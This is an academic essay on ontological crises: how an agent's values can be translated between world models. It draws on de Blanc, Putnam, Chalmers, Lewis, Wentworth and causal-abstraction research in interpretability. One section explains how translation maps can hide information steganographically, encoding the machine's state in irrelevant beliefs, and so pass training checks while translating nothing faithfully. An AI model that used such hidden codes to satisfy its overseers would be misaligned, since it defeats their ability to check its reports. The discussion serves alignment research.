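The six-cycle has homomorphisms onto both the three-cycle and the two-cycle, because its states can be counted modulo three or modulo two. No symmetry turns a map onto the three-cycle into a map onto the two-cycle.

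When a model is symmetric, de Blanc's requirement that φ depend only on structure also conflicts with his requirement that φ be the renaming when the models are isomorphic. Rotating the six-cycle by one place leaves its structure unchanged, so a rule that depends only on structure and returns a single map must give every state the same translation. The map must therefore be constant, even when the old model is an identical six-cycle. In that case there are six perfect renamings and no structural reason to choose any of them.

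Something that has the same meaning in both models can break the tie. Suppose the agent hears a bell in states 0 and 3 of the new model, and the bell rings in states a and x of the old one. Only the map that sends 0 to a fits, since the map that sends 0 to x would have the bell ring in states 0, 2 and 4. An action can also break the tie. If "reset" leads to state 0 in the new model and to a in the old one, then φ must send 0 to a. Known starting states work equally well, but a vague starting belief does not. If the agent thinks all six new states are equally likely at the start, matching its old starting belief fixes only the total weight φ gives to the three-cycle.

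Observations and actions can't break a tie if they share the symmetry, as they do in the duplicate-state case.

### Hidden codes

Viteri's search for a better training method began with two maps. One translated a machine's state into a human's state. The human's model then advanced that state by one step, the other map translated the result back, and the training compared it with the machine's own next state. A map back should prevent the first map from discarding information, but Viteri saw that the pair could reach zero loss without translating faithfully. The first map could encode the machine's state in an irrelevant part of the human's beliefs, such as details about the location of one of Jupiter's moons. The human's step would leave those details unchanged, and the second map could decode them and compute the machine's next state itself. The human's beliefs about everything else could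 be nonsense. Viteri calls this steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous.

He first blamed the freedom of having two maps and removed one. This left the commuting square, which the uniform map satisfies. He then restored the second map but reversed the route, mapping a human state into the machine's model, advancing it one step there and mapping it back. He tested this on the two cycles, with the five-state model as the human's. He hoped the first map would send a to 0 or 3 with equal probability, and x to 0, 2 or 4. State a matches 0 and 3 when the six-cycle is read modulo 3, and x matches 0, 2 and 4 when it is read modulo 2.

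If the second map is a nonlinear network that receives these probabilities as numbers, however, the numbers can serve as a code. Viteri points out that with unlimited precision this would work even if the machine had only two states. The first map could give one state a probability of 0.1 for a, 0.2 for b, 0.3 for c and so on, and the second map could look up what each number stands for.

Viteri considered drawing a single machine state at random from the distribution, so that the second map would not receive the probabilities, but he thought this was also ad hoc. It would not have been enough in his own example, because the six machine states can serve as labels for the five human states. The first map can send a, b, c, x and y to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The machine's step turns these into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which the second map translates as b, c, a, y and x, so every prediction is correct. With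 the maps Viteri hoped for, if the machine ends in state 1, the human's next state might be b or y. The best guess is b, which is right only 60 per cent of the time in that case if all five human states are equally likely at the start, so training would favour the maps that use machine states as labels.

De Blanc's rule has a similar weakness, because it can assign zero cost to a map that breaks the commuting square. For example, the old model might again have the permanent states g and h, and the new model two states that alternate, with only one action. If φ pairs the new states with g and h, and φ⁻¹ pairs them the opposite way round, then φ⁻¹ adds the alternation that the old model lacks, and all four terms of the cost are zero even though φ breaks the square. With a second action that changed nothing in either model, these maps would no longer have zero cost, because φ⁻¹ can't both swap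 the states and leave them alone. Requiring a round trip to return every state unchanged would also rule out these maps, but models with different numbers of states can't meet that requirement in both directions.

Viteri eventually concluded that only limits on what the maps and models could represent would protect against codes, and he mostly gave up on the problem. He also came to think the human simulator problem was "basically unsolvable" for anyone trying to align a separate AI. He turned instead to brain–computer interfaces, in which a brain and an artificial predictor would learn to predict each other.

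### Putnam's rock

Codes work because the maps may group and label states in any way. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states. His argument implies that a rock runs any program that a mind runs.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. The argument can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching it, so each of the seven minutes has its own set of states. If we map the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes to A, and its states in the other minutes to B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the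 automaton should.

Chalmers objects that this matches only one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from an A state to a B state even if it had reached the A state another way or its surroundings were different. Every state of the automaton, including those this run never visits, also needs a physical counterpart with the right successor. In terms of state maps, φ must be surjective and the square must commute everywhere.

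He then shows that these conditions are easy to meet if the automaton has no inputs. A system meets them if it has a clock, which goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For example, a clock and a two-position dial implement Viteri's five-state model. With the dial in the first position, successive ticks map to a, b, c, a and so on. In the second position, they map to x, y, x and so on.

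Inputs make the conditions harder to satisfy, because the same state can then have several successors. But a system that records all its inputs avoids this difficulty, since the map can use the record to determine which state the automaton would have reached. With such a record and a dial, a device that always outputs zero implements a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer.

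A map from an agent's new model to its old one could have the same fault. Suppose the new model's states include a complete record of the agent's actions, and the new model predicts the same observations as a deterministic old model. Then φ can run the old model on the record and ignore the rest of the new state. This map preserves both forecasts and dynamics, but like the human simulator, it carries no information about what the new model has discovered.

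Chalmers tries to rule out trivial maps by dividing the automaton's state into components, each in its own region of the physical system, and requiring the right transitions for every combination of their values. To meet this requirement trivially, a system would have to store information about all the other components in each one. With three components, the storage triples at every step, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is more than any physical system could hold. Chalmers still wants to exclude the logical possibility of such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same data from place to place.

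Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending a weaker version of Putnam's result. It holds that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton passes through on one run. Whatever this implies about minds, a trace is not enough for translating a utility function. An agent compares plans by predicting the results of actions it may never take, so the map also has to cover the states those actions would lead to.

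Chalmers's conditions can't guarantee a unique answer either. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and compares it to a computer running two programs. Multiple implementations are harmless if the aim is to show that implementation is objective, but an agent with one utility function to translate faces the same ambiguity as with the five maps.

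### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a related point in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of the right number of things has whatever structure one likes, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. We can draw the structure as a diagram of dots and lines, pair each dot with one thing in the collection, and define a relation R that holds between two things whenever a line joins their dots. We therefore learn only how many things there are from the claim that some relation gives the world this structure. Russell conceded in a letter that his thesis was "either false or trivial".

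Requiring R to be a genuine relation, and not just a list of pairs, does not ensure that it is an important one. Newman gave the example of a diagram in which one dot has lines to three others. If that dot is labelled with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters, the lines show which pairs have labels from different alphabets. This is a genuine relation, but an unimportant one. Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same difficulty, tried to restrict his theory to "founded" relations, which are natural and can be experienced. He proposed to treat foundedness as a basic concept of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman find absurd.

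Other philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell and argues that structural knowledge reduces to knowing how many objects there are on only one of them. *Is Structure Not Enough?* argues that the triviality charge doesn't show that structural claims are uninformative. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends the structuralist by taking relations in intension, which means that a relation is identified by more than the pairs of things it holds between.

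An agent in an ontological crisis is in a better position than Russell, because its new model already has transitions. A map has to respect these, and the agent can't invent others to make a map fit. The objection applies again if the agent may also redefine the new model's variables while it looks for a map. Russell replied that he had assumed one relation that people can perceive and that also connects perceived events to unperceived ones. That relation would give part of the structure a fixed meaning, as the bell does in the cycle example.

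### The non-linear representation dilemma

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that redefining the variables makes causal abstraction trivial too. They study attempts to show that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm, where the network is the detailed model and the algorithm is the simple one. Researchers first apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations in each layer, then assign some of the transformed coordinates to each variable of the algorithm.

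To test the result, researchers run the network on one input and replace a variable's coordinates with their values from a run on another input. They then undo the transformation and let the network finish. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the two outputs agree.

The theorem states that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map makes them agree after every swap, provided that:

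- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with one to spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof has something in common with Chalmers's ever-growing components, but it doesn't need storage to grow. A real number has unlimited digits, so each transformed coordinate can hold a complete code for the state of its layer, from which one can calculate any variable of the algorithm. A swap may then produce a combination of coordinates that no input would produce without a swap. The alignment map can send that combination back to any unused setting of the layer, so one can pick a setting from which the network gives the output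 that the algorithm requires. There are always enough such settings, because they are uncountable and the combinations are countable.

This proof relies on infinite precision and covers only swaps of values that some input can produce. It also doesn't show that anyone could find the map from limited data, which Sutter and colleagues tested with experiments. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must determine whether the first two being equal matches the last two being equal. With linear alignment maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, it exceeded 80 per cent even when the network had random weights. Accuracy for another algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector,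 stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to alignment maps that were still too small.

The experiments also included language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after an opening that mentioned both Juana and Kristi. Only the two larger sizes learned to do this, but the nonlinear alignment maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These random models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the alignment map must have supplied whatever ability the score reflects. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so part of what the map supplied was memorised.

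*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a reply from the same year, treats the theorem as a descendant of Putnam's argument and a similar one by John Searle. The paper notes that philosophers had presumed causal and counterfactual conditions, like those of Chalmers, would block such arguments. The theorem shows that these conditions are not enough if there is no limit on how the map may first transform the states.

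### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network encodes its variables linearly. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps and rotations can locate a variable in a neuron that plays no causal role. In a three-neuron example, u and v both hold a value z, which is 1 or −1, w is 0 on every input, and the output is v + 2w, so u has no effect on it. If we rotate the coordinates so that one of them is (u + w)/√2, replace that coordinate with its value from an input where z is z′, and then undo the rotation, w becomes (z′ − z)/2 and the output becomes z + (z′ − z) = z′. The output changes exactly as if z had changed, so the test locates z in u and w, although the network uses v.

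Requiring linearity can also exclude correct maps. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. More fundamentally, whether a map is linear depends on how we write the model down. If we recorded the cube of every activation instead, the network would behave as before, but most linear maps would stop being linear. Sutter and colleagues noticed that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the network's own performance. This inclined them to favour linearity, though they say they can't justify that formally.

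Simplicity is a more general restriction. A preference for maps with short descriptions would count against Putnam's rock, whose map needs a separate entry for every minute, and against most codes. But it would also favour constant maps, and it gives no reason to choose between maps that differ only by a rotation of a cycle. The length of a description also depends on the language, and Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of physical states. Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one.

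A related safeguard is to fit the map on some states and test it on others. The agent can do this without knowing the right translation, because it has both models and can check whether the square commutes on the held-out states. The test with new names worked this way and exposed a bad map. But constant maps, all five maps of the six-cycle, and the map that reads a record of past actions commute in every state, so no such test can reject them.

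Locality may be the restriction with the best independent support. If both models describe the same room, the designers can require φ to translate what is at each place in the old model using only what is at that place in the new one. This would rule out maps that encode facts about a diamond in beliefs about Jupiter. The designers can use the locations of the agent's sensors and motors to match places between the models without first knowing the rest of the translation. However, the restriction has no effect if an alignment map can scramble the places beforehand. It is also no help when the new theory revises space itself, and it rules out correct maps for anything that moves around the way data in virtual memory does.

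Designers could also judge a restriction by checking whether it recovers translations that people have already worked out, such as the quantum definition of temperature. They would still need to know the right translation in those cases and to assume that the new case is similar.

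## Whether values refer to a role or to what fills it

People trust the physicists' translation of temperature because the new quantity has the same causes and effects as the old one. Fire raises it, contact between bodies evens it out, and it makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. The philosopher David Lewis generalized this reasoning into an account of what scientific terms refer to.

### Lewis's definition of theoretical terms

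In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) considers a theory that introduces new terms alongside words people already understand. Replacing each new term with a variable turns the theory into a description with blanks, and any set of things that makes the description true is a realization of the theory. If there is exactly one realization, the new terms name its members. If there is none, they name nothing, which is why we say that phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off, doesn't exist. Lewis holds that the terms also name nothing if there are several, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

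Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. He says that Y set a bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except this story. If they learn that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis calls the parts that X, Y and Z play in the story their causal roles. A term's causal role consists of the causes and effects that the theory gives to whatever the term names.

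Lewis's account fits temperature, though he doesn't use it as an example. Molecular motion fills the role of temperature, while a thermometer's reading only normally agrees with it. Holding a match to the bulb raises the reading but leaves the gas in the tank unchanged. If a map only had to match observations, it could pair temperature with the reading. Requiring the map to commute with interventions rules that out. Lewis's account therefore supports the criterion that a map should preserve causal role.

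A role can also stay the same when our account of the underlying physics changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website of technical explanations, considers how to tell an AI system what a carbon atom is. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of unknown particles. Carbon bonds with other atoms in the same way whatever those particles turn out to be.

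One of Lewis's examples from 1970 is very close to a state map. A theory describes a machine by laws of the form "in this state, that input leads to such a state and such an output". Engineers later learn how the machine works in terms of moving parts, currents and voltages. If only one assignment of physical conditions to the named states obeys the laws, the engineers can deduce which condition each name refers to. Lewis argued that such identifications can follow from the new theory and the definitions of the old terms, whereas most philosophers of the time thought scientists had to add them as extra hypotheses, accepted for simplicity. Lewis's method would give de Blanc the systematic procedure he wanted, at least when the old theory survives intact and has a single realization.

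Whether there is a single realization depends on how many words keep their old meaning. Lewis fixes the meaning of every term people already had, including terms such as "bigger than" that also apply to unobserved things. This avoids much of the difficulty behind Newman's objection. He says he would not be surprised if someone who used only an observation language "ran into trouble with multiple realizations". De Blanc's agent is nearly in that position, since only its action and observation symbols carry over to the new model.

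### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) raises the same question about human values. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which are latent variables in their world models. They care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Suppose an AI system asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. If she marks down only the worlds whose news reports show mass graves, the system may learn to prefer unreported killings to reported ones.

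But the variables may not correspond to anything outside the person's model. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. An AI system that planned with her model would inherit its mistakes, and one that planned with a better model might find nothing in it that corresponds to ghosts. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which variables in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in hers.

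On Lewis's account, a latent variable corresponds to whatever in the new model fills its role well enough, provided that exactly one thing does. This works for Wentworth's example of trees, a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that even an alien could use to make predictions. The account requires a description of the role. Wentworth's AI system lacks one because it sees only the person's behaviour, but an agent in an ontological crisis can consult its own old model.

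### Roles and their occupants

Even a perfect description of the role doesn't determine whether the agent's values refer to the role or to what fills it. Lewis notes that different physical states may fill the role of pain in different organisms. Someone who wants to reduce pain might want less of the neural state that fills the role in humans, or less of whatever fills it in each creature. If a different state fills the role in an octopus, only the second goal covers the octopus.

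Lewis says a phrase like "the property of being in pain" can refer either to the property that fills the role in the actual world or to the property of having whatever fills the role in the world under discussion. He thinks the second reading, based on the role, is better. That reading suits pain, but it doesn't suit everything people value. A widow who treasures her wedding ring would not accept an exact copy in its place.

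The agent's old utility function may not show whether a goal is about a role or about what fills it. As long as each role had only one occupant, both readings gave the same utilities, so the programmer had no reason to choose between them. She could hardly have expressed the choice in a finite state model anyway, because a state there has only transitions, observations and a utility. De Blanc's rule and the criteria based on commuting squares therefore treat every goal as a goal about a role.

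### The argument for causal role

One can argue for the causal-role-preserving criterion from what a utility function is for:

1. An agent values things in order to act on them.
2. Acting well requires knowing what would happen under interventions.
3. A translation that loses interventional structure gives the agent false answers about this.

If all three premises are true, a map that fails to preserve causal role will misdirect the agent's actions.

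The first premise is false as a claim about people. Wentworth's examples include a person who went missing ten years ago and may be living happily, though we will never find out. We can care about her without being able to do anything for her. A weaker premise is enough for the argument: a utility function affects choices only through things the agent can influence. Wentworth says much the same of his idealised agent, which never has to compute its whole utility, only how the utility changes with the variables its actions affect. Even the weaker premise has an exception, because leaving food in the forest for the missing person is worthwhile only if she is alive and there. To value leaving the food, the agent needs a translation of a fact it can't change.

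The second premise is stronger. In the earlier drug example, a doctor who relied on the observed survival rates would have harmed patients. Evidential decision theorists, who rank actions by what each would be a sign of, reject the premise as a general rule, and Wentworth's setup assumes a causal decision-maker. But the premise requires less than the criterion, because an agent needs to know only the results of its own actions, which its transition matrices already contain. Interventions on inner variables matter to the agent only if it or something else might make them.

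The third premise is the weakest. The agent makes its predictions with the new model, so a poor φ can make it misjudge the results but can't damage its knowledge of causes. This happens in the common-cause case, where the agent sets both observed variables to 1 and judges the result as if it had changed the coin, which it hasn't touched. The map treats signs of the coin as the coin itself, which is harmless while the agent only watches.

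In the lamp case, by contrast, the models differ about how lamps behave, and the agent should adopt its new belief about that without changing its goal. Suppose the agent wants the lamp lit, and it moves from the follower model, in which the lamp comes back on by itself, to the keeper model, in which it stays off. The identity map does not preserve causal role, because the models differ on what happens after something forces the lamp off. Yet an agent that uses the identity map predicts, correctly by its new model, that a lamp someone turns off will stay dark. It counts this as a loss and guards the switch, as would anyone who wanted the lamp lit and had learned that it doesn't relight itself.

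So the argument shows that φ should not map what the agent values to a mere sign of it, because acting on the sign can change it without changing what the agent values. It doesn't show that φ must meet the full criterion and reproduce every causal claim in the old model, including the false ones.

### Impostors

The copied ring is an objection to any role definition, because a good enough copy does everything the original does. One reply is that a role includes causes as well as effects. The widow's husband gave her the original, and he never touched the copy. If the new model records where each ring came from, a map can use that information to tell them apart.

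The reply depends on a record of the ring's history. In a finite state model, the past affects the future only through the present state. If swapping the rings changes nothing afterwards, bisimulation allows a modeller to merge the two states, which removes the ring's history from the model. A designer who wants to protect goals that depend on that history has to include it in the state and forbid the merger.

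Most impostors match the original less completely. Wentworth wants an agent to distinguish a smile from a rictus grin that looks the same. The agent may not be able to tell them apart in a photograph, but bad news would end the smile and not the grin. The causal criterion can also use inner variables that no photograph shows, which is how it detects the thief who covers the camera.

### Differences that do nothing

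If two old states have the same causes and the same effects, they have the same role, so no criterion based on roles can justify valuing one above the other. Absolute rest and absolute uniform motion in Newtonian mechanics are an example. The usual defence of such criteria is that the difference can't affect a decision, since no action brings about one state instead of the other.

That is true of the difference between the states, but the utility of the state that replaces them can still matter. Suppose the agent in the duplicate-state case could take another outcome, worth 0.4, instead of entering k. De Blanc's average gives k a utility of 1/2, so the agent would enter k. If k were worth 0, it would take the other outcome. A better reply is that the new model contains nothing that distinguishes g from h, so no rule for reading that model would improve on the average. The programmer has to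 supply k's utility by saying what she would want if the difference turned out not to exist.

### Roles with no occupant, or several

Old theories are usually false in some detail, so nothing exactly fills the roles they describe. Lewis therefore lets a term name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, provided that it is near enough and nothing else is equally near. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, and it was really 11:37, "Y" still names Peacock. Lewis admits that the idea of a near-realization is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", and an agent would need the analysis. De Blanc's cost function is one attempt at it, though it sets no limit beyond which the agent should conclude that nothing fits.

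Papineau's objection is harder to answer. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), he observes that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definitions of its terms. In the lamp case, one could define a lamp as something that gives light, or add that it relights itself after someone turns it off. If relighting is part of the definition, there are no lamps in the keeper model. Lewis points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. Likewise, the more of the old model the designer counts towards a role, the less likely it is that several things fill the role and the more likely it is that nothing does.

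A philosopher of language can conclude that a term names nothing, but an agent whose values use that term must still compare plans. An agent that stops believing in ghosts can do this fairly easily, as long as its old model included states without ghosts.

Phlogiston is a harder case, because in the old chemistry all wood contained it. Suppose an agent wanted its woodpile to stay full of phlogiston. Lewis says that phlogiston theory "comes nowhere near being realized", so the word names nothing. But φ matches whole states and doesn't need a counterpart for every term. It can send "unburnt wood" to "wood full of phlogiston", since fire ends both, and the agent will protect its woodpile as before. This is a good translation if the agent wanted fuel, but if it valued phlogiston for its own sake, the new goal is only a substitute.

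Relativity offers two candidates for Newton's mass. Rest mass doesn't depend on an object's speed, but the rest masses of the parts need not add up to that of the whole. Relativistic mass is conserved but grows with speed. Under Lewis's rule for ties, Newton's term would refer to nothing. For an agent, however, a tie matters only if the candidates lead to noticeably different utilities. If its goal concerns ordinary objects, the choice matters little, because at the speed of an airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion.

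Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this willingness to carry on by comparing it to "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new theory must reproduce the old observations. Heliocentric astronomy, for example, still has to explain why the sun appears to rise. Similarly, someone whose moral ideas rest on a mistaken picture of the world should look for what those ideas correspond to in the correct picture before giving them up. This is a sensible default, but the woodpile example shows that a rescued goal may differ slightly from the original.

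An agent that changes models repeatedly also has to decide which version of a role to keep. Lewis describes two options for a term whose theory scientists keep revising. They can redefine the term with each revision, but many small changes in meaning may then add up to a large one that nobody notices. Or they can keep the original definition and let the term name whatever comes nearest to filling the original role. Lewis doesn't choose between them. For a utility function, keeping the original definition looks safer. The agent would store its first model and translate directly from it each time, so errors wouldn't build up along a chain of maps.

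### Preserving only what the values need

The woodpile and the two masses suggest instead requiring a map to preserve only the distinctions the utility function uses. In *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, Jenner takes this view of models in general, with the agent's objective setting the least that a model must track. This minimum may not be unique. Jenner calls one model finer than another if the second model's state can be computed from the first's, and two models can each track something the other leaves out, so that neither is finer.

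Jenner also suggests that values tend to follow dynamics. People care more about the leading digits of a quantity than about its thousandth decimal place. He thinks this is because multiplication, which depends on the leading digits, is so common in our universe. It would be somewhat surprising to find people with that preference in a universe where quantities were only added. If he is right, a map that preserves dynamics will often preserve what matters to people without referring to their values.

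Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a precise condition for preserving values. They consider a person who judges an AI system's behaviour by its features. She gives each feature a weight, and the value of a possible course of events is the weighted sum of the degrees to which it has each feature. Her feedback, however, depends on the features she believes are present. If she misses a security flaw when reviewing code, for example, her feedback doesn't account for the flaw, even though the flaw lowers the code's actual value.

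A human belief model, in their terms, lists the features, the degree to which each is really present, the degree to which the person believes it is present, and the set of weights she might hold. A morphism from one such model to another is a linear translation of weights. It has to meet three conditions for all the weights she might hold:

- The translated weights are among those that the second model allows.
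- Every course of events keeps the same value.
- Every observation gets the same feedback.

A linear translation of features in the opposite direction, from the second model to the first, gives a morphism if it reproduces both the real features and the believed ones. The direction reverses in the same way when a map φ from new states to old ones turns the old utility function U into U∘φ, which is defined on the new states.

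But a morphism can exist even when no translation of features does, because it only has to work for weights the person might hold. If she always gives two features equal weight, a second model that records only their sum is enough, even though no one could recover the separate features from it. Likewise, merging g and h would be harmless if they had the same utility.

Lang and Forré's main example is a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. There are 16 arrangements, but treating rotations and reflections as equivalent leaves three, in which the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonal to it. The person giving feedback cares whether the hand presses the button, not how the scene is oriented. She watches from below, so she can't tell an arrangement from its upside-down mirror image. If her values might depend on orientation, her feedback leaves them uncertain, because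 a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in everything she reported. If we know in advance that orientation doesn't matter to her, her feedback determines the value of every course of events.

How much a translation must preserve therefore depends on the size of the set of possible weights. A morphism requires a full translation of features if any weights are possible, but a single feature called "goodness" is enough if only one set of weights is possible. Lang and Forré point out that this trivial model is useless for learning someone's values, since writing it down requires already knowing how good everything is. A designer who expects to correct the utility function later should allow for a wide range of weights, because otherwise the map may merge states she wants to tell apart.

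An agent in an ontological crisis faces a similar circularity. Lang and Forré's two models describe the same courses of events, so one can check whether their values agree. The agent has only the new model's courses of events, and to check them it must work out how far each old feature is present in each one, which is the translation problem itself. Their condition is therefore more useful for identifying unnecessary parts of a known translation than for finding an unknown one.

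### How much a wrong map can cost

Preserving values also suggests a way to measure the difference between two candidate maps. Suppose they send the same new state to distributions p and q over old states, with a total variation distance of δ. The translated utilities differ by

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)Uᵢ

On some old states p exceeds q, by a total of δ, and on others it falls short by the same total. The difference in utility is greatest when the whole excess falls on the best old state and the whole shortfall on the worst, so it is at most δ(U_max − U_min).

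In de Blanc's corridor, his map splits the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Another map might send it entirely to cell 3, which makes δ about 0.5. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the range is 3, so the two translated utilities can differ by at most 1.5. They are 1.5 and 2, a difference of only 0.5. The bound is loose because the maps differ only in how they weight cells 2 and 3, whose utilities are 1 apart. If the agent cares only about reaching the right end, both cells have utility 0, so the two maps give the same translated utility.

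The bound extends to plans. If two maps differ by at most δ at every state, and the agent values only the final state, then the expected utility of any plan changes by at most δ times the utility range. A plan that leads by more than twice that amount under one map also leads under the other, so with δ = 0.05 and a range of 3, a lead of more than 0.3 is enough. If the agent adds up utilities over several steps, the required lead grows in proportion to the number of steps. The calculation compares the two maps only with each other, so two human simulators could agree perfectly and both miss the theft.
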